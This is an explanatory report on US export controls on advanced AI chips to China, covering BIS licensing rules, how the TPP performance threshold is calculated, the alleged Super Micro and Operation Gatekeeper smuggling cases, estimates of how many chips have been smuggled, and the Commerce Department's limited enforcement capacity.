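# How Congress responds to breaches of AI chip export controls on China

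## What the chip controls forbid and who is responsible for them

The United States requires sellers to get an export license before they send advanced AI chips to China. The license is government permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer for a stated use, and "advanced" here means powerful enough to require one. Nvidia, a California company whose processors train and run much of the world's AI, designed most of the chips in dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides license applications and investigates violations under a law Congress passed in 2018. Chips have still reached restricted buyers through smuggling, licensed sales, rented computing abroad and foreign chip factories. In November 2026, several congressional committees began seeking testimony and records about possible diversion of Nvidia's chips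 and about the Commerce Department's decisions.

### Why the chips need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives a military reason for the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, because AI models that run on such hardware can improve the design and use of all of these. It adds that China wants the models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. But the same chips can also be used to train a shopping assistant. Export law calls goods with both civilian and military applications dual-use, and the hardware itself doesn't show which use a buyer intends. BIS therefore bases its main restrictions on how powerful a chip is and where it is going, and adds separate rules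 for buyers and uses that it considers dangerous.

Officials decide whether to grant an export license under a review policy that sets how they treat applications. They may presume denial, presume approval, or weigh each application case by case. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and a presumption of approval for most other places where the chips need a license. The policy for China also covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there, even when they order chips for a data center in another country, such as Malaysia. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to case-by-case review for China, subject to conditions.

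Under the regulations as they stood in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license applicant to submit a purchase order and the total computing power of the chips, and it generally caps the license at the quantity on the order. Other departments take part in the review. BIS can attach conditions to a license and can later suspend or revoke it.

The obligation also continues after the first sale. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines an export as a shipment out of the United States, a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change, within a foreign country, of end use or end user (whoever finally uses the chip, as opposed to the reseller that bought it). All three can require a license. Diversion, which means moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country that the rules forbid, is therefore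 an offense. Remote access fits these definitions badly, because a Chinese company that rents time on a chip in another country uses it over the internet and no chip crosses a border.

A person who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The government can impose civil penalties without showing willfulness, up to a maximum per violation of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For chips, the limit that matters is twice the transaction value, which is $1 billion on a $500 million order of servers.

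### The 2018 Act and the regulations

Congress enacted the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Congress often attaches unrelated measures to the NDAA because it nearly always passes. The Export Control Reform Act directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. It directs the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, to keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security, and to require licenses based on those lists. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work through the Export Administration Regulations. The item list covers advanced AI chips under entry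 3A090 and computers that contain them under entry 4A090.

The best-known list of foreign persons is the Entity List. Exports to the foreign organizations it names need a license, which BIS usually refuses. The chip entry covers a type of product going to a group of countries, whoever the buyer is, while an Entity List designation applies to a particular buyer and can cover products far less sensitive than an AI chip. The list misses a new shell company until someone adds its name.

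Congress wrote both national security and export competitiveness into the Act's policy section. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing the two as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive branch for decades. Under the policy section, officials are to use controls only after fully considering the economic impact, and only as far as necessary. They are to preserve American military superiority and also American technological leadership, which the U.S. Code ties to the ability of US firms to compete in global markets. Congress also warned in the section that unilateral controls on goods widely available elsewhere tend not to work.

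Officials have used this text to defend nearly opposite policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited technological leadership when it tightened the chip rules in 2023. When it loosened them in January 2026, it called the change necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

Congress also let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) move fast. It exempted the agency's work under the Act from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments, and from the general statute under which people challenge agency decisions in court. When companies complained that the first chip rule had given them no time to prepare, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire key chipmaking machines. That is a good reason to tighten controls quickly, but the exemption also covers rules that loosen them, and BIS used it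 for the January 2026 change.

### How US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips and has them made by foundries, which are factories that produce chips to other companies' designs. Its main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. A chip could travel from Taiwan to Singapore and on to China without entering the United States, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would not apply to it.

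The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is the direct product of such technology or software. The second test applies very broadly in this industry because advanced chip factories depend on American tools. The related de minimis rule covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts.

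An item that is subject to the regulations does not always need a license. The seller also has to check the item's classification, destination, end use and end user. The foreign direct product rule therefore has several versions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out in a table. Each version pairs a kind of American input with a kind of foreign output and a list of destinations or buyers.

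Some versions of the foreign direct product rule work through the Entity List. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first wrote one for the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, and in 2022 extended the approach to Chinese organizations with alleged roles in advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. A footnote beside an organization's name on the list shows that the wider rule applies to it. Earlier in 2022, BIS had gathered the scattered versions into one section of the regulations, which made them easier to find (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

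These rules give the United States legal authority over chips in a warehouse in Singapore, but they don't put an inspector there. Congress acknowledged in the 2018 Act that controls work best when other governments apply them too.

### Total processing performance

BIS needs a number to separate the chips that require a license from those that do not, and the one it uses is total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

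$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate takes three numbers and computes A × B + C, which is most of what a neural network does. Manufacturers count this as two operations in their advertising, and the 2 in the formula matches that habit. In practice one can therefore take the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS, or TFLOPS for numbers with a decimal point), and multiply by the number of bits.

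The score takes bit length into account because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Otherwise, a company could choose whichever precision made its chip look slow. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800, the main threshold. Chips at or above it fall under the strictest part of the entry.

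Under the rule, if a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The score must be calculated from the chip's speed on "dense" calculations. Many chips can run faster by skipping zeros when the data contain enough of them in the right pattern, which is called sparsity. Manufacturers often publish the faster sparse figure, which for Nvidia's chips is double the dense one.

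The H200 shows how this works. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes this chip, and the data sheet from NVIDIA (2023) gives it 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits, with a footnote that the figure is with sparsity. The current specifications from NVIDIA give the same number. Halving it leaves 1,979, and

$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

or 3.3 times the threshold. The 16-bit figure leads to the same place: 1,979 with sparsity, so 989.5 without, times 16. At 64 bits, the precision that traditional scientific computing uses, the best speed is only 67 TFLOPS and the score is 4,288, which would slip under the line if the highest score did not count. Somebody who forgot to halve the sparse figure would get 31,664. There is a check on that mistake, because the January 2026 policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and the Bureau of Industry and Security names the H200 as an example.

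TPP is harder to determine for the B200, a chip from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. An unofficial table, the-dsvolk's *NVIDIA DC Chips Comparison*, lists it at 2,250 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers in a row labeled "sparse." The label seems wrong, because the same row lists the H200 at 989 TFLOPS, which is Nvidia's dense figure. The B200's TPP is 36,000 if its figure is also dense, or 18,000 if it is sparse. Both scores are far above 4,800, but only the higher one exceeds the 21,000 limit of the January 2026 policy.

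Nvidia designed the H20, another Hopper chip, for the Chinese market to stay under the 2023 limits. Its commonly reported speed is 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | Generation | Dense speed | TPP | Relative to 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 0.5 times |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
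| B200 | Blackwell | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

Nvidia designed the H20 to score just under 2,400, where the 2023 rule's second test becomes stricter. That test applies to chips scoring below 4,800 and measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It stops a seller from replacing one forbidden chip with several small, efficient ones. A chip that scores between 2,400 and 4,800 needs a density below 1.6 to fall outside the entry, while one that scores between 1,600 and 2,400 needs a density below 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368, and a chip with that score passes if it is larger than 740 square millimeters. The H20 is a Hopper chip, which measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is roughly 2.9.

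The rules are looser for chips meant for gaming and other uses outside data centers. The entry does not apply to those below 4,800, and sellers of those above it may be able to use a license exception that involves notifying BIS.

TPP measures only arithmetic. It leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, which often limits how fast a finished AI model can answer users. The H20 was weak at arithmetic but had high memory bandwidth, so it was more useful than its TPP suggests. BIS has since added a bandwidth limit, but only for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy, where a chip must also stay below 6,500 gigabytes per second to qualify. The H200 meets this limit, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

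### The rules from October 2022 to May 2025

BIS has rewritten the controls about once a year, partly because chip designers kept building up to the edge of them.

- On October 7, 2022, BIS released the first chip rule. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) records, parts of it took effect that same day and others on October 12 and 21. It created the entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, restricted supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and required Americans to get a license before supporting the production of certain chips in China. A chip counted only if it also had very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and could go to China without a license.
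- In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and put TPP and performance density in its place, which caught both of those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to a much longer list of countries, and added five new "red flags," warning signs that should make a seller suspicious. The rule took effect on November 17, 2023, and the H20 followed.
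- In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and on more chipmaking equipment, along with new versions of the foreign direct product rule.
- In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security aimed it at the global spread of large chip clusters and of the most advanced AI models. It extended the chip license requirement across the world, with exceptions for close allies and quantity limits for most other countries, and for the first time controlled the weights of certain closed models, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. A separate rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), published on January 16, set out due diligence measures for chip orders.
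- In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a license too, although it was below the published thresholds. The 2018 Act allows this: Commerce can impose a license requirement on a company by specific notice.
- On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

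The withdrawal left the older controls on China in place but ended the attempt to manage where chips went in the rest of the world, which is where diversion happens.

### Who in Congress has a hand in it

Responsibility in Congress is divided among several committees. The Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee have the clearest claim. Senate rules give the Banking Committee jurisdiction over export controls, and the U.S. Code requires the President to notify both committees before changing the export regulations and to explain why. A bill to amend the 2018 Act would normally start in one of them.

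The House select committee on China investigates and recommends, but it cannot send a bill to the floor, so its influence depends on working with committees that can. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the select committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, was seeking testimony from Nvidia jointly with Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee and Rick Crawford of the House Intelligence Committee. The intelligence committees matter because much of the evidence about Chinese procurement is classified. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, sent his own requests to Nvidia and to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. These chairmen may soon lose their posts, since control of Congress changes hands in January 2027.

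The tax committees, Senate Finance and House Ways and Means, became involved because of a tariff. The January 2026 policy applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they can go to China, and the administration collects a 25 percent tariff on their entry. In a letter dated November 12, 2026, the two committees' senior Democrats, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, called this an apparently unconstitutional tax on exports and announced an investigation (Senate Committee on Finance, 2026). The administration imposed it as a national security tariff on imports. The committees oversee both tariffs and taxes, so they can claim access to records about chip licenses, which they would otherwise struggle to justify.

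Two other sets of committees can influence export controls without writing export law. The appropriations committees set BIS's budget each year, which determines how many people can read license applications or visit warehouses. The armed services committees manage the NDAA.

None of these committees can grant, refuse or revoke a license. Congress set no performance threshold and named no chips in the 2018 Act, for sensible reasons. Thresholds go out of date within a product cycle, a slow public debate gives buyers time to stockpile, and judging a buyer takes intelligence reports and technical staff. The Act also gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to enforce the rules by inspecting exporters' books, checking shipments after delivery, seizing goods and issuing subpoenas.

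Commerce must keep license applications and investigative files from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest, but it must give them to a congressional committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" when the chairman or the senior minority member asks. Including the minority member is unusually generous, since the minority party in Congress generally cannot compel anyone to produce anything. "Appropriate jurisdiction" is vague, and a department that wanted to resist the tax committees could dispute whether they qualify. A committee that receives the files may not disclose confidential material in them unless the full committee votes that secrecy is against the national interest.

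The Act gives Congress no vote on new rules. The Banking and Foreign Affairs committees receive notice of a rule, but the Act gives them no power to stop it. A majority that dislikes how Commerce uses its discretion has to pass another law, if necessary over a presidential veto. By mid-November 2026, senators were again trying to legislate through the defense bill. A proposed amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to countries of concern, which would take that decision away from Commerce.

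## How smuggled chips reach China and how many get through

Most of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from American court papers, mainly from two cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a ring that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States. In March 2026 it charged three men, including a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers through Southeast Asia. A server is a computer built for a data center, and one for AI work usually holds eight chips. One man in each case has pleaded guilty, and the others who have answered the charges deny them. Much of the route described below is therefore still allegation.

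### From the factory to a Chinese buyer

The route starts with an order that names a false end user. In the Super Micro case, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the court papers, ordered servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder and a senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, told Company-1's executives what to order. The end-user documents should have shown Super Micro's compliance staff that the end user was false, but they allegedly didn't because the defendants and Company-1's executives had prepared them together.

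A false destination can also keep the government from learning of a sale in advance. In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege, buyers said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which the chips could be exported without a license. As a result, no one had to apply for a license that BIS could refuse, and only the supplier was in a position to judge the buyer.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, bought chips this way from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. According to court papers that The Wire China reviewed, Hsu's company, Hao Global, paid $10.8 million in October 2024 for 60 circuit boards that each carry up to eight H100s. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was American, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. Lenovo calls the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork,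 and the court papers do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether Lenovo should have looked harder at its customer.

The first buyer can also be a real company with a lawful business. CBS News found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had acquired Nvidia chips and sold or leased them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). That isn't necessarily illegal, but each resale puts another owner between the manufacturer and the end user.

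The payments should have raised suspicion too, but a supplier sees only the last transfer. Prosecutors say that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on a $55.6 million order, which Lenovo saw as a payment from Houston.

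Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. If these allegations are true, the audits failed because people under suspicion could influence who carried them out and what the auditors saw.

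Nvidia inspects some large installations itself. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists a $120 million order large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

The next document is the shipping declaration. Hsu's first shipment traveled from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong with little difficulty. BIS agents stopped his second in Atlanta in February 2025, and CyberScoop reported that its shipping information was incorrect and misclassified. This is the clearest example in the court papers of a successful border check. The ring then allegedly moved its goods through warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's name with an invented brand and the paperwork described the chips as adapters. Investigators found five such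 shipments and say the chips went to Canada and probably on to China.

In the Super Micro case, the unlawful crossing took place abroad, at a border that American customs officers do not guard. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's own facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes for China. Sending them on to China required a US license that nobody had.

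BIS can also check a shipment after delivery. It inspected Company-1's purchases in December 2025, seven months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe. Two brokers, including Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, whom prosecutors call a fixer, allegedly prepared for the visit by putting some of the same replicas back on display with server labels and serial numbers. Surveillance cameras recorded the brokers doing this, and the images are now part of the case.

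A tip rather than a routine check exposed the New York warehouse operation. In May 2025 BIS agents learned of pallets of chips in New Jersey, sent in an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them, and an associate offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly organized a team to inspect the goods before the associate paid. After the payment, three trucks arrived to collect the chips, and the agents detained the cargo.

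Selling smuggled chips is not a crime in China, Epoch AI notes, so dealers can advertise them. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Many sellers handled dozens at a time, and one described an order for 2,000.

### Charges, pleas and what remains unproved

Sun is the only defendant in the Super Micro case to have admitted guilt. On October 8, 2026, he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting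 trial. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had not appeared in court by October 10.

Prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao to the case in a new indictment on December 8, 2026. Shao is a Chinese national who allegedly paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China. Some of the servers were allegedly for Megaspeed and its customers, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Megaspeed is the Singapore company at the center of the congressional inquiry into Nvidia. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for. The Justice Department says one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

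Super Micro is not a defendant either. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said in March that the defendants had deceived the company. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

The $2.5 billion figure that news reports usually give for this smuggling case is what Company-1 paid for all the servers it bought in 2024 and 2025. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) uses the same figure and says the case would be the largest export control violation in US history. Prosecutors specifically say that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also allege that most of Company-1's servers ended up there, so if they are right, the true figure is more than $1.25 billion.

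The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* values the chips in Operation Gatekeeper at $160 million or more, which corresponds to about 7,000 chips, but that total covers everything Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export." Epoch AI, working from Hsu's plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China, and the government seized more than $50 million worth. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on October 10, 2025, and the court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026. Yuan and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the New York businessman who allegedly directed the relabeling, had pleaded not guilty by early 2026 and faced a jury trial in Houston.

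Authorities have brought at least five other cases since early 2025. The House select committee on China lists the first four below in a report discussed later in this section. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* names the defendants in the Thai case. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* and Viviani's *$300 million smuggling ring sent computer chips to China, DOJ alleges* (2026) both describe the most recent arrest.

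| Date and place | Defendants | Allegation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Singapore | Three people, after nine arrests | Used a shell company as false end user for Dell and Super Micro servers | Not stated |
| August 2025, Los Angeles | Two Chinese nationals and their front company, ALX Solutions | Sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars |
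| November 2025, Florida | Four people linked to a real estate front company, Janford Realtor | Exported chips through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in transfers from China |
| March 2026, United States | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Tried to buy 750 servers for China through Thai front companies | $170 million |
| October 2026, California | The owner of a technology company | Helped smuggle servers with Nvidia parts to China | More than $300 million |

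These are charges rather than convictions, with one probable exception. On June 12, 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The defendant was probably one of the two in the ALX case.

### Smuggling as one of four routes

The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) covers these cases along with China's other sources of AI technology. The committee published the report on April 16, the day of a hearing on the same subject. The summary lists four ways China gains access: it buys chipmaking equipment, buys advanced chips lawfully, smuggles the chips it cannot buy, and extracts the abilities of American AI models through fraud. The full report also covers renting chips abroad and deceiving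 foreign foundries.

The evidence on equipment comes largely from sales figures. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the major foreign toolmakers. It accounted for 26 percent of the Dutch company ASML's sales of one important class of machine in 2022 and 70 percent in 2024. For lawful chip purchases, the House Select Committee on China cites the January 2026 change in license policy and reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese firms.

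The committee's evidence on smuggling comes from the prosecutions and from press reports about DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. In February 2026, Reuters cited an unnamed senior Trump administration official as saying that the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. These reports are some of the only public evidence about who ends up using smuggled chips, and they rely heavily on anonymous sources.

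The evidence on extraction comes from American AI companies and concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. These companies compete with the labs they accuse, but only they have the account records.

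The word "steal" in the title covers both conduct that the committee says is plainly unlawful and conduct that it says exploits gaps existing law does not clearly reach. The committee's list of cases shows that smuggling, or at least the smuggling that authorities catch, has grown in size and sophistication. The committee does not estimate how many chips have got through.

### Estimates of the total

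The first serious estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. In June 2025, CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total much higher, at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the computing power that China acquired that year for training AI models.

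CNAS built a probabilistic model from known cases. One of its main methods multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had counted some dealers, but few had seen a dealer's accounts. Epoch AI later used the same range for sales per dealer, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This roughly sixtyfold range explains much of the spread in the results.

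Epoch AI's April 2026 study covers smuggling through the end of 2025 and approaches the total from two directions. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. A B200 counts as more than two. The first calculation starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains:

$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{alleged chips} \times \text{share that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

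The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales it up for smuggling that authorities and reporters missed. The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 800,000 at 25 percent (Epoch AI's median), and 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

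The second calculation starts from the market inside China:

$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{dealers} \times \text{chips per dealer}}{\text{share of smuggled chips sold through dealers}}$$

Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers. A Chinese company that arranges its own smuggling would leave little trace in the dealer market. Epoch AI's two methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which it combines into an estimate of 660,000. That would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

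| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The analyst Aqib Zakaria produced the ChinaTalk figure by projecting the CNAS estimate for 2024 forward, so it has the same limitations and adds a guess about growth. Epoch AI's market calculation also draws on CNAS. The three results are fairly close, but they share assumptions about what dealers sell, so their agreement is weaker evidence than similar results from independent estimates would be.

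The December 2026 indictment complicates Epoch AI's first calculation. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total: about 141,000 H100-equivalents from Super Micro, and about 111,000 from a gap between the chips Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centers. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate companies with separate suppliers. Prosecutors now say that defendants in the Super Micro case obtained servers for Megaspeed. If both figures count some of the same machines, the total is too high. But Epoch AI also allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China, and the new charges make that less likely.

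Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. The comparison also misses chips that arrive by other routes or that importers declare as other goods.

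Nvidia long said it had found no evidence of diversion. In early 2026 a spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centers from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically," because data centers are complex and Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. This is a reasonable argument against the largest projects. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, agrees that schemes like the one in Houston probably cannot supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that developers of the most advanced models need. But he says a research institute or military user can do a lot with a smaller cluster. Buyers also seem willing to go without Nvidia's support, since smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

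Nvidia's position had changed by December 3, 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang denied that the company had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

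## Why the Commerce Department misses violations

An enforcement unit of about 300 positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly responsible for catching chip smugglers. It also polices exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and every other dual-use good. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said the unit "should be orders of magnitude larger." The administration requested a smaller increase, to about two and a half times the money and a little over twice the positions.

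The table gives Kessler's figures for the enforcement unit in fiscal 2026 and 2027. The 2024 figures and the count of officers abroad in mid-2025 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). The later totals for the whole agency come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
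|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Officers posted abroad | 12 (mid-2025) | 25 | 65 |

Only some of these positions are for agents who can make arrests. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators in mid-2025, and the 2027 request would add 290 agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* (2026).

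### License review

A separate unit of engineers and analysts, which had 218 positions in fiscal 2024, reviews license applications with other departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

These reviewers can stop a bad sale only if someone applies for a license. In both of the large smuggling cases, the buyers allegedly named end users for whom the seller didn't need a license. When a company does apply, the reviewers rely mostly on documents. In fiscal 2025, BIS visited the buyer before deciding on a license 54 times, about once for every 560 applications.

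Lack of experience is also a problem. A trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) called the agency "chronically understaffed" and said it was losing many of its people. Reviewers also follow whatever policy is in force. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The agency cites this as proof that it has become stricter, but the drop also means that a change of instructions can matter more than a change in staffing.

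### Visits to buyers abroad

After a shipment, BIS can send someone to look for the goods. An analyst uses export records, licenses and intelligence reports to pick a shipment. An export control officer, usually one posted to a US embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer and recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had disappeared. BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, including 54 before licensing.

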